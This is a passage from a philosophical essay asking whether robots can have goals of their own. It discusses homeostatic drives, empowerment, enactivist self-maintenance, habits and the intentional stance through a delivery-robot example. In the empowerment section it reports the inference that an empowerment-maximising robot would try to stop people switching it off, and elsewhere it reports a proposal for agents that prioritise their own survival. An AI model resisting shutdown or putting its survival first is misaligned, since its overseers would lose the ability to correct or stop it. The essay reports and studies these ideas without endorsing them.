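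One experiment suggests how a need could shape behaviour without anyone writing a rule such as "dock at 20 percent". In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) gave a simulated robot an artificial metabolism, modelled on a set of microbial fuel cells, and let its controller evolve while it dealt with two kinds of resource. States resembling motivations emerged. When the researchers then altered the metabolism, the robot became worse at anticipating events, even when the change made the metabolism much less restrictive. Its controller had become fitted to one particular body. The motivation-like states were self-generated in a fairly strong sense, although the researchers had set the problem and the conditions under which controllers evolved. The experiment does not show whether the simulated robot had anything to lose.

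### Turning a need into a reward

In Toda's games, food matters only because it leads to ore. In "Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability" (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin propose a theory of how animals learn in which the need itself is the source of value. A homeostatic drive is the tendency to keep an internal variable near a set point. The size of the drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces that distance.

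A simplified version for a single battery squares the distance. With charge *h* and a set point of 100, the drive is

D(h) = (100 − h)²

and the reward is the drive before the action minus the drive after it. At a charge of 40 the drive is 3,600, at 70 it is 900, and at 100 it is zero. Charging from 40 to 70 therefore earns 2,700, and charging from 70 to 100 earns only 900. The robot takes in the same 30 units each time, but they are worth three times as much when it is needier, much as a sandwich is worth more to someone who has missed lunch. The squaring produces this effect. If the drive were the plain distance, both charges would earn 30.

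Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers many variables at once, such as temperature and blood sugar, and they proved that chasing this reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing. Learning systems usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring drives, so most of the terms combine when one adds the rewards up:

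total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, so it can only get more reward by making the later drives smaller, preferably soon. This also answers the worry that such a robot would run its battery down just to get the reward for recharging. Draining the battery from 100 to 40 reduces its reward by 3,600 now, and recharging adds 3,600 later, when it counts for less.

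A robot with this reward and no other would be useless, since once it was full it would have no reason to leave the dock. Designers have to add the errands. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, does so by subtracting a homeostatic cost from the reward for the task:

r = r_task − λc

Here *c* measures how far the internal variables have strayed outside their preferred ranges, and λ sets how heavily that counts against the task reward. Suppose the robot should stay above 30 percent charge, *c* is the square of the shortfall, and a delivery earns a reward of 15. At 20 percent charge, *c* is 100. If λ is 0.1, the robot loses 10 and should still deliver the parcel, but if λ is 1, it loses 100 and should stay on the dock. Candia-Rivera suggests that a reward of this form may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal trouble. With a fixed λ and a finite *c*,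 it can't guarantee that, because a large enough task reward would still outweigh the penalty. The complete design therefore has a separate layer that puts stability first when it conflicts with the task.

Interoception is an animal's sensing of its own internal condition, and the framework extends the term to machines by function. A robot's battery reading is interoceptive when it belongs to a shared internal state that affects which actions the robot chooses, what it expects and how it explores. A reading that only appears in the owner's app is telemetry. The robot would anticipate deviations as well as correct them, for example by charging at noon because requests cluster in the evening. It would also explore to learn about itself, perhaps by climbing the ramp to the garden to find out how much charge it takes. These abilities could make the robot considerably more reliable, but Candia-Rivera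 denies that it would have "existential concern or lived significance" and intends the biological vocabulary as a guide to engineering.

The equations do not require a body. A character in a computer game can have a hunger bar with a set point of 100 and earn the same rewards for eating, though no one thinks anything bad happens when the bar is empty. For needs to give a robot a stake in what happens, something real has to depend on the variable.

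Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio tried to supply that missing part in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Engineers usually protect a robot by making it tougher, but Man and Damasio proposed making it vulnerable, with soft materials that can tear and are full of sensors that detect the damage. The robot's body would really be at risk, and the robot would use its internal signals to keep that body within the limits in which it can go on working. Man and Damasio argued that under certain conditions such a machine might acquire a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings, and might care about what it does. They also connected this with concern for others.

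Man and Damasio's proposal is tentative. A tear in a robot's skin changes what the robot can do, and a sensor can detect the tear, but a car with a pressure sensor in each tyre has both of these features on a small scale. Man and Damasio would reply that a living body has regulation throughout, not just a few gauges. They may be right that this matters, but it is still unclear how much regulation would be enough, or why it would make damage bad for the machine.

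Other researchers want AI systems to have such needs for practical reasons. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) think that language models make things up because they don't care about the truth. They recommend agents that prioritize their own survival, and expect such agents to learn the value of truth from the consequences of their errors. But they use "embodied" so broadly that it covers a network router that senses and manages traffic. They also point out that social media recommendation systems are under evolutionary pressure, which ties their human-designed goals to their survival. If the threat of being replaced by a better product is enough to create needs, then a program without a body can have them too, and the body no longer explains where the goals come from.

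### Keeping options open

A set point of 100 is a number that somebody typed in. *Empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids set points altogether. It measures how much an agent's choice of action could affect what the agent later senses. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions A to later sensor states S′, starting from the present state s:

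E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A)

I(S′; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the sensor state provides about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. The agent needn't follow the maximizing distribution, which is used only to measure the channel.

When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that the robot can reach and its sensors can tell apart. If the delivery robot can reach 16 such states from the hall, its empowerment there is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. In a cupboard where it can only turn to face the wall or the door, it has 1 bit. With a flat battery, every command leads to the same state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Empowerment also drops to zero if the motors work but the sensors have failed, because the robot's actions then make no difference that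 it can detect. A robot that maximises empowerment moves toward states in which it would have many distinguishable options, whether or not it uses them.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is a "truly intrinsic value function". The robot can calculate it from its own sensors, actuators and knowledge of how they are connected. The formula includes no task or external reward. It applies to any body, still applies if the body changes, and doesn't depend on what any sensor reading means.

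They also think empowerment tracks a robot's existence better than an energy level does. A robot that someone has switched off may have a full battery, but its empowerment is zero because it can do nothing to restore its control. (They infer that a robot which maintains its empowerment would try to prevent people from switching it off.) A robot that keeps its empowerment up also preserves its ability to keep doing so, a circular structure they find in living things. In a 2014 simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived when energy was scarce, though nobody had programmed in a description of death for them to avoid.

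Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make a robot's existence precarious, and that either designers have to specify the danger or it has to arise from the way the robot depends on its surroundings. They also assume that the boundary between the robot and the world has already been drawn. They call the value function sufficiently intrinsic but admit that, in their set-up, it does not emerge from the system itself.

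Designers influence the result more than the general formula suggests. If they give the robot coarser sensors, which distinguish four rooms instead of 16 places, the same position in the hall is worth 2 bits instead of 4. They also decide how many steps ahead the robot looks. A goal that mentions no task is not automatically the robot's own, since engineers could install the same formula in a thousand robots, just as they could install the instruction "carry out the household's requests". But the formula does more than such an instruction to let the robot's own body and surroundings determine which states it values.

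### Who chose the set point

One objection to all these proposals is that designers chose the set point, the weight λ or the formula, so the goal is still assigned. Researchers in the enactive tradition reject built-in value systems largely for this reason. Defenders answer that people don't choose their own set points either. Evolution fixed human body temperature at about 37 degrees and made people thirsty when they lack water, yet a person's thirst is still their own. Daniel Dennett has similarly compared genes to designers.

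The reply weakens the objection. If a goal could not be a system's own when its basis came from outside, people would have no goals of their own either. Anyone who would still exclude robots has to explain why a designer's choice is different from the effects of natural selection. Popa's appeal to the designers' purpose is not enough, because farmers have bred cows for milk and a cow's hunger still belongs to the cow.

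Even if a goal that came from outside can be a robot's own, it doesn't follow that this robot's goal is. A thermostat's set point came from outside too. The human case is stronger because the body's temperature set point is tied to what keeps a person alive, and someone whose temperature settled at 45°C would die. An engineer who lowers the delivery robot's target charge from 100 to 80 percent, however, may well make its battery last longer, because lithium-ion cells age faster when they are kept full. A robot that always charged to 100 percent would satisfy its drive but wear out its battery sooner.

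People can also have a stake in something without a drive to pursue it. Starving is still bad for a patient who has lost all appetite. If losing the drive doesn't remove the stake, giving a robot a drive need not create one. The stake has to come from what the body stands to lose, and at present a robot loses very little when its battery runs out. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that switching off an ordinary robot usually does it no harm, because it doesn't have to keep repairing itself to stay intact, although it would eventually decay if nobody switched it on again. A mouse that ran out of energy in a corridor would be dead by morning, but the delivery robot can stand there all night with an empty battery and work normally once someone pushes it back to the dock.

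## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that machines have no goals of their own because a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest. A delivery robot with a flat battery, for example, still exists the next morning. An organism has to keep going because it consists of the activity of taking in matter, building it into itself and getting rid of waste. If that activity stops for good, only the material is left. Jonas inferred that an organism is concerned about its own existence, while a machine has nothing to be concerned about because it loses nothing by resting.

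Two groups of researchers have built theories on this contrast. Enactivists study the mind and think that it grows out of the way living things maintain themselves. Organisational theorists, many of them philosophers of biology, try to work out exactly what arrangement of parts allows a thing to maintain itself. Applied to robots, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
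2. Success or failure can matter to a system only if it could cease to exist and has to act to prevent this.
3. Only a system whose own activity continually produces and maintains it is in that position.
4. To pursue goals, and not merely last, such a system must also distinguish better circumstances from worse ones and act on the difference.
5. No present robot produces and maintains itself.
6. Therefore no present robot has goals of its own.

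The numbered premises are a reconstruction. Premise 1 only repeats that an intrinsic goal requires a stake, and people who think bodily needs are enough would accept it. They would reject premise 3, because they think a body that can run down or break has enough to lose even if somebody else built it and repairs it. The argument allows that a future machine that maintains itself could have goals of its own, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the premises state only necessary conditions.

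### From Kant's tree to Di Paolo's adaptivity

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning something that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree, which makes its own wood from what it takes in, produces more trees, and has branches and leaves that keep each other alive. Kant required that the parts of a natural purpose exist for the sake of one another and the whole, and also produce one another. The wheels of a watch exist for the sake of the whole watch, but no wheel makes another wheel. Kant did not think science could explain natural purposes. He treated purpose as an idea that people need to make sense of organisms.

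In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the living cell as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Varela later extended the idea beyond molecules. He called a system organisationally closed if its processes depend on each other for their own production and together form a recognisable unit. His candidates included the immune and nervous systems.

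Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell either maintains itself or has died, so every state short of death counts as equally good for it, and death can't count as bad for a cell that no longer exists. Autopoiesis alone therefore can't explain why a hungry cell is worse off than a well-fed one. To explain this, Di Paolo added *adaptivity*. A living system can survive within a certain range of conditions. When an adaptive system gets close to the edge of that range, it can tell whether it is heading toward the edge or away from it, and it acts to turn back if it is heading toward it. A bacterium that swims to where there is more sugar when it runs short is adaptive, while one that drifts in a sugary broth until the sugar runs out is not, though it may be just as alive.

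The delivery robot does something similar when it heads for the dock with its charge at 25 percent and falling. But engineers chose the range in which it keeps its charge, and leaving that range does not destroy the robot.

### Why a hunger signal is not enough

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) give the fullest application of these ideas to robots. They accept that purposive behaviour requires a sensorimotor loop, in which a robot's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes its next movements. Without a loop, the robot could not adjust to the results of its own actions. Roboticists had been building such loops since the late 1980s, and their machines became sturdier and more flexible. But a thermostat also has a loop, as does Jonas's example, a homing torpedo. The torpedo senses the ship, steers, and senses again, but the goal of sinking the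 ship belongs to the navy. A loop is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to have its own goals.

Engineers might try to give a robot goals of its own by adding something that represents what it wants. The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that encode hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke agree that such inputs help to produce the behaviour, but they say the robot's "desire" to drink is at best a metaphor. In their view, the inputs only make the route from sensors to motors more complicated. They would make the same objection to giving the delivery robot a homeostatic drive.

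This objection needs some support, because nothing labels the neurons behind human thirst either. The difference has to lie in what the signal is connected to. Froese and Ziemke illustrate this with a robot, imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving around a tabletop without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart counted it as cognitive because it acts to satisfy these constraints. Froese and Ziemke add the constraint that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing matters to the experimenter and not to the robot.

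They conclude that things can matter from a system's own perspective only if it has both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. They call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI, because an engineer who assembles a robot part by part has already determined what the robot is. Engineers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, and nobody knew how to do this for anything as complex as a robot.

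Froese and Ziemke don't think the fly-eating EcoBot-II would solve the problem even if it could feed itself indefinitely, because the robot would remain if the microbes in its fuel cells starved. They do find the arrangement promising, since foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power the foraging. If anything there were autonomous and had goals, it would be this loop running through the robot, its microbes and its surroundings, rather than the robot itself.

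### Who sets the standard in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to come closer, because the system learns from the results of its own behaviour. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) examine how much closer in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so he has no obvious reason to understate what it can do. He and Rafiee ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria for success come from the system or from outside.

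In Rafiee and Sutton's account, a program trained on labelled examples neither evaluates its own behaviour nor sets the criteria for doing so, because people supply the correct answers. A traditional planner can check whether it has met a goal that somebody specified, and a control system can continuously measure how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning goes further by evaluating whole courses of action, including their delayed effects. If the delivery robot learned in the home, it could discover that an easy shortcut through the garden is a bad choice because its wheels get muddy and it has to wait to be let back into the house. But it would count the delay as bad only because somebody wrote a reward function that penalises late parcels. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that the agent does the evaluating itself, but the criteria still come from outside.

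Many working robots don't get even this far, because the reward usually plays no part after training. Rafiee and Sutton also discuss methods that make the criteria less rigid by rewarding a system for learning or for gaining control. But they find that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. It might concern the agent's battery, hardware or learned skills.

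In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that machines can have only purposes that come from outside their own organisation, while organisms must define their own goals to stay alive. They write that true motivation can only come from precariousness. They connect this with the problem of relevance, arguing that nothing can be relevant to a system if nothing is good or bad for it. An organism lives in a "large world", where it has to work out which of countless features matter, while an algorithm operates in a "small world", where its rules have already defined every problem.

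That argument combines a claim about ownership with a claim about ability, and the claim about ability looks much weaker now. The humanoid that Huh and colleagues connected to a general-purpose model tidied a kitchen it had never seen, so it must have picked out the dirty cups and ignored the pattern on the tiles. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the cups were relevant to the people who wanted a tidy kitchen, not to the robot. If so, a system can be very good at picking out what is relevant to someone else, and a robot's competence is little evidence either way about whether it has goals of its own.

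### Closure of constraints

"Maintains itself" is a loose phrase. It could seem to include the delivery robot, which recharges itself, and exclude a cat, which needs food from outside. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make the phrase more precise by distinguishing the matter and energy that flow through an organism from the structures that channel this flow. Matter and energy enter and leave the organism, while the structures, which the paper calls constraints, maintain each other.

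Take a process in which A becomes B over some period τ. A structure C is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

- C makes a difference to how the process goes.
- The features of C that make this difference are conserved through the process, over the period τ.

Blood vessels are constraints on the movement of oxygen, because they carry it to the tissues and keep their shape while doing so. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse. An enzyme is a constraint on a chemical reaction, because it speeds up the reaction and is unchanged afterwards. Over longer periods, enzymes decay and blood vessels change, so something has to replace or repair them. If a constraint C₂ acts on the process that produces or repairs another constraint C₁, then C₁ *depends* on C₂.

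A set of constraints is *closed* if every member depends directly on another member and also helps to produce or repair another member. (Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two closed sets, so that two unrelated organisms don't count as one.) A much simplified cell has a closed set of three, where each arrow means "helps to maintain":

enzymes → membrane → ribosomes → enzymes

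A cell's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane. The membrane holds in the materials the cell uses to build ribosomes, and the ribosomes assemble proteins, including the enzymes. If the cell lost any of the three, the other two would eventually decay and nothing would replace them.

Some constraints affect the loop or result from it without belonging to it. The rock basin around a pond helps keep the cell alive, but the cell does not help maintain the basin. A mineral crust left behind by the cell may divert the water flowing past, but it does not help maintain the cell. Montévil and Mossio's diagram has five constraints, with three in the closed set and one of each of these kinds outside it. They also exclude the water cycle. Rain feeds rivers and the sea feeds clouds, but these are stages in a single flow, and the cycle does not produce the sun that drives it or the ground that directs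 it.

The delivery robot contains many constraints. Its gearbox, for example, converts the motor's motion into the right wheel motion, and a trip leaves it practically unchanged. But a factory made the gearbox, and a technician will replace it. Apart from small jobs such as updating its map, no part of the robot helps to produce or repair another. The robot recharges its battery, but the charge isn't a constraint on driving, because driving uses it up. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) makes the same point about cars, which, unlike cells, don't construct the structures that turn their fuel into useful work.

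The robot is part of a wider loop: it delivers parcels, so people buy robots like it, and the sales pay for more gearboxes. But this loop works only because customers and a company act on purposes of their own, so it gives no reason to think the robot has any.

The definition may include more systems than its supporters want. Suppose the household gave the robot a 3D printer. The printer makes new fingers for the robot's gripper, and the gripper clears and realigns the printer's nozzle. Each helps to maintain the other, so on a literal reading they form a closed set, although a factory made nearly everything else in both machines. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think that closure beyond the living world is highly unlikely. If a gripper and a printer are enough for closure, they can't be right. If more is necessary, the theory has to specify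 how much of itself a system must maintain, which the term "closed" alone doesn't do.

### Four attempts to get closer

In 2000, Di Paolo reported a simulated robot that adjusts to having its vision inverted. The robot had a light sensor on each side and a small neural network that controlled its movements. An evolutionary algorithm selected for robots that approached lights and whose neurons fired neither too much nor too little. Whenever a neuron's firing left the acceptable range, a rule changed the strength of the neuron's incoming connections until its firing returned to that range.

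Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots turned away from the light, which upset the firing of their neurons, and the connections began to change. Some of the robots eventually approached lights again, although evolution had never exposed them to swapped sensors. They also adapted to several other disruptions that were new to them.

The experiment illustrates adaptivity well, but only in what Froese and Ziemke call a weak form. The robot had no constitutive autonomy. Di Paolo set the acceptable range for its neurons, and a neuron that left this range did not threaten the robot's existence. The connection between steady neurons and finding light was also an accident of how the robots had evolved. A network could stabilize while its robot was still driving away from the light, and then nothing would prompt the network to change.

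Wyder and colleagues worked on the body instead. Their *Robot Metabolism* (2025) describes robots made of motorised bars that lengthen, shorten and attach to one another with magnets. Loose bars crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded into three-dimensional ones. One tetrahedral robot added an extra bar to itself and used it rather like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

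These robots grow, and they can use parts from other robots, but each bar comes with a ready-made motor, battery and magnets. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll noted that people assemble a watch from finished parts, while a newt develops outward from a single cell. The truss robots are assembled the way a watch is. If a tetrahedron falls apart, its bars still work, whereas the parts of a dead cell decay. The robots therefore don't have constitutive autonomy, though they come nearer to it than the delivery robot does. They also don't show adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, because building a controller that detects a threat to the robot's survival and responds by growing was not a goal of the work.

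Xenobots are made of living cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis* and are less than about a millimetre across. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues announced them in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm tested shapes in simulation, and the researchers built promising designs from skin cells and contracting heart cells. Some moved roughly as the simulation had predicted, and they closed up again after the researchers cut them. In 2021 the team reported that groups of xenobots could sweep loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots that moved.

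The cells in a xenobot are adaptive and clearly have constitutive autonomy, since they rebuild themselves as other living cells do. It is less clear whether the xenobot as a whole qualifies or is just a well-organised collection of cells. It has no mouth or gut and normally lives for days on the yolk stored in its cells, but its healing suggests that it actively maintains its structure. If it qualifies, then something can have a designer and still have goals of its own. However, the researchers took that self-maintenance from the frog rather than creating it. The aim of crossing a dish in a straight line, which the algorithm selected for, would still belong to the researchers.

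A computer model by Ikegami and Suzuki addresses constitutive autonomy by simulating a cell whose membrane keeps breaking and repairing itself. The repairs happen more often on the side facing away from food, so the cell moves toward food. Froese and Ziemke regard it as a simple model of how a goal can belong to a system. But the cell can't regulate this movement, and enactivists disagree about whether a simulated cell maintains itself or only represents a cell that would. In 2009 Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that met both requirements.

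### Lasting and doing well

The fact that a system maintains itself doesn't show that anything is good or bad for it. Mountains last a long time but have no interest in lasting. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the inference isn't logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

Defenders can point out that self-maintenance makes it possible to be wrong. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that the bacterium *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. It seems natural to call this a mistake, by a standard that neither Adler nor anyone else set for the bacterium. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure in a similar way to define functions. On this account, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps to maintain the organism that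 maintains the heart, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function.

This explains malfunction well, but malfunction isn't the same as harm. A heart valve can fail without anything being bad *for the valve*. To explain harm, we also have to assume that the whole organism, unlike the valve, can be better or worse off. Most people believe this about dogs, but many doubt it about bacteria. Closure doesn't explain the difference, because dogs and bacteria both have it.

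A candle flame is a harder case for Jonas. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. The flame has to keep burning to exist, and a draught can end it, so it fits his description of an organism fairly well. Closure of constraints gives a reason to exclude it. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) lists candles and tornadoes among systems whose processes sustain one another but whose constraints do not necessarily do so. The wick channels the melted wax, but the flame didn't make the wick and slowly burns it up. The flame arguably does produce one constraint, the current of rising air that draws in oxygen, but a single constraint can't form a mutually dependent set. The flame also lacks adaptivity, because it does nothing to prevent itself from going out when it is about to.

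That answer is principled, but it relies on something less compelling than mortality, which gave Jonas's idea its appeal. Flames can go out too, so mortality alone doesn't exclude them. It is much less obvious why the number of constraints a system renews, and how they are connected, should make anything matter to the system. Mossio and Bich themselves describe the status of simpler self-organising systems as controversial.

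Dormant organisms are a problem for this view because they can be at rest and still exist, as Jonas said machines can. A dried-out tardigrade has almost no detectable metabolism and can revive years later when it gets wet, and clinics store frozen human embryos for decades. Enactivists can reply that these organisms maintain themselves whenever they are active, while the delivery robot doesn't do so even then. This seems right, but it means the important difference is that the robot does nothing to rebuild itself even when fully charged, not that it can survive overnight with an empty battery.

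Many organisms also act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the females of many octopus species stop eating while they guard their eggs and die around the time the eggs hatch. If all of an organism's norms came from maintaining itself, the octopus would be making a mistake by not eating. One reply is that the norms come from maintaining a larger system. Mossio and Bich allow that systems above the level of the single organism might have closure, and a bee colony is a plausible example. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so for them the larger system would have to be something like the line of parents and offspring. That explanation is close to an appeal to natural selection, which enactivists had hoped to do without.

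A better reply is that a system must maintain itself to have goals, but not all of its goals have to be about survival. On this view, the octopus can care about her eggs because being alive makes her able to care at all. This also fits people, who write poems and go on hunger strikes. But it weakens the argument about robots. If a goal need not serve survival, defenders of the view have to explain why only a system that works to survive can have one.

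### Habits in place of metabolism

Some enactivists have loosened the requirement. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, develop Di Paolo's suggestion that engineers might build robots that acquire habits instead of robots with a metabolism. Their example is a person who smokes or drinks coffee every morning. Smoking doesn't help the body survive and usually damages it, but the habit sustains itself because repeating it shapes the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make it possible. The habit is also precarious in its own way, because it may disappear if the person stops smoking for long enough. Kiverstein and colleagues call a system with a network of such habits *sensorimotor autonomous*, and they think situations can be good or bad for it depending on whether those situations help sustain the network.

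Under this proposal, whether the delivery robot's behaviour counts as a habit depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it has learned to wait outside the study. If its network stopped changing when training ended, it will wait there in the same way whether it has done so every day or not at all for a year. The behaviour doesn't depend on repetition, so it isn't a habit. But if the robot keeps learning, and each wait strengthens the connections that lead it to wait again, the behaviour might sustain itself, and fade if a closed door prevents it. Fairly ordinary machines could then have sensorimotor autonomy, though not constitutive autonomy of the metabolic kind.

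It is harder to see what the robot would lose when the waiting habit fades, since it still exists and can deliver parcels as well as before, perhaps better. Smokers who quit also lose a habit, and they are usually glad of it. Kiverstein and colleagues could answer that an agent consists of all its habits, so losing all of them would end the agent even if the machine survived. That is more plausible for a person with decades of connected habits than for a robot with one. It also strangely implies that a factory reset would be a kind of death, while the loss of an arm might not be.

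Kiverstein and colleagues look for a mathematical model of sensorimotor autonomy in the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It describes living things as staying within the limited range of states in which they can go on existing. States outside that range are improbable for them, and the principle calls such states surprising. A fish, for example, should rarely find itself on a beach. A system can't calculate surprise directly, but it can keep down a quantity called free energy. In its standard form this is

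F = −ln p(s) + KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | s))

Here s is what the system senses and x is the state of its surroundings. The first term is the surprise. The second measures the gap between q(x), the estimate of the surroundings encoded in the system's internal state, and the best possible estimate from s. This gap is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and a system that keeps F low also keeps its surprise low.

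This description also fits things that nobody thinks have goals, such as pendulums. If two pendulums hang from the same beam, their motion shakes the beam until they swing in step, and one can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's movement and minimising free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which covers pendulums, from an adaptive kind in which a system chooses between sequences of actions by comparing the free energy it expects from each. Such a system seeks information as well as the outcomes it prefers. For example, the delivery robot might look into the hall before setting off because it isn't sure that the parcel has arrived. In a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues, an artificial bacterium learned to swim toward food in this way.

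Kiverstein and colleagues address two objections. The first, for which they cite Froese among others, is that living things have a history of growing, changing form and learning skills, while a system that keeps returning to the same set of states would keep no record of how it got there. They reply that some systems never settle into any one state and so can carry their history, but they acknowledge that the formal models still have to be built. The second objection comes from Aguilera and colleagues, who argue that the mathematics applies only to systems that affect their surroundings in the same way as their surroundings affect them. That would rule out agents, which have to be the active source of what they do. Kiverstein and colleagues hope the principle can still describe agents approximately.

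A more basic difficulty is that the preferences may come from the modeller. Most models of this kind work within a set of possible actions that the modeller has specified in advance, and if the modeller also enters the preferred outcomes, those outcomes are assigned to the system just as a reward function would be. The mathematics describes systems that pursue their own goals and systems with assigned goals equally well. Many researchers treat the free energy principle as a tool for predicting behaviour and draw no conclusions from it about how a system is really organised. Kiverstein and colleagues reject that reading because they take sensorimotor autonomy to be a real property that some systems have and pendulums lack.

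## The view that goals are ascribed and none is original

Other thinkers doubt that people's goals differ deeply from a robot's. Some hold that having a goal just means behaving in ways that others can explain and predict by ascribing that goal. Some add that human goals also come from an outside source, so a robot's goals are as much its own as a person's are, even though engineers supplied them.

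### Purpose as the correction of errors

This view has its modern roots in engineering. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) explained purpose by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls what a system does next. The idea grew out of Wiener's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

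Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished machines that serve a purpose from machines that pursue one. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands aren't heading for any final position. They called a homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that aiming is part of how it works, not that it chose its target or has a stake in hitting it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues supported the comparison with living things by pointing to a shared fault. A machine that chases a moving light and overcorrects will swing further to each side until it misses. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They concluded that the same analysis of behaviour fits both machines and organisms, and that they had so far found no difference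 in kind between the two.

By this standard the delivery robot docks purposefully if it homes in on a signal from the dock, but not if it plays back a fixed series of turns. Jonas objected that such a machine has nothing to lose. The account also has trouble with goals whose object doesn't exist. If the household sends the robot for a parcel that never arrived, the robot may search the hall thoroughly, yet a missing parcel sends back no signals. Rosenblueth and colleagues also defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as" directed to a goal, a phrase they admitted was vague. Dennett later built a theory around that kind of interpretation.

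### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do, and all three work for a delivery robot. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's present state and predicts, for example, that the robot will stop if its electronics are soaked. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as its makers intended and predicts that it will go to the dock when its charge falls below 20 percent. From the *intentional stance*, one credits it with information and goals and works out what it would be rational for it to do. The robot has a request for the parcel and can see that the corridor is blocked, so it will probably come through the kitchen.

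Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better by asking what a good player would do. Dennett calls anything that people can predict this way an intentional system. His definition does not require the system to "really" have beliefs and desires, and he thinks doubts about whether it does are misplaced. The definition also does not depend on what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the same person can take one stance when playing against the computer and another when repairing it.

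This view seems to ascribe goals too easily, because one can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the *unity condition*, under which talk of goals is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that no single simple mechanism covers. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the link between chemical and movement covers every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. But an animal may respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. If these episodes have nothing in common except that each time the animal could get food and did what would get it, then it is legitimate to say that the animal wants food.

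Bennett stresses that the condition concerns the complexity of behaviour, not the difference between animals and artifacts. The delivery robot meets it fairly well on errands. A spoken request or a typed message can start one, and the robot may have to open a door, go round a chair or ask somebody to move. It meets the condition less well on recharging, because a single reading always starts the trip, even if the route varies. So the condition gives more support for ascribing the goals the household sets than for ascribing the one goal that seemed to come from the robot's own needs.

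Bennett also wants the pattern to be more than a coincidence, so there must be some reason to expect that an animal that has run and climbed for food will also dig for it. The reason may be that its ancestors survived because they had mechanisms for getting food, or that the animal itself has learned what works. Bennett mentions that deliberate creation could also explain the pattern but sets it aside. For a robot, creation and training are the obvious explanations. On this version, whether a robot's behaviour has the right pattern is a fact about the robot, and Bennett suggests that Dennett drop the word "stance" because it makes the matter sound more optional than it is.

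### A robot built to last until 2401

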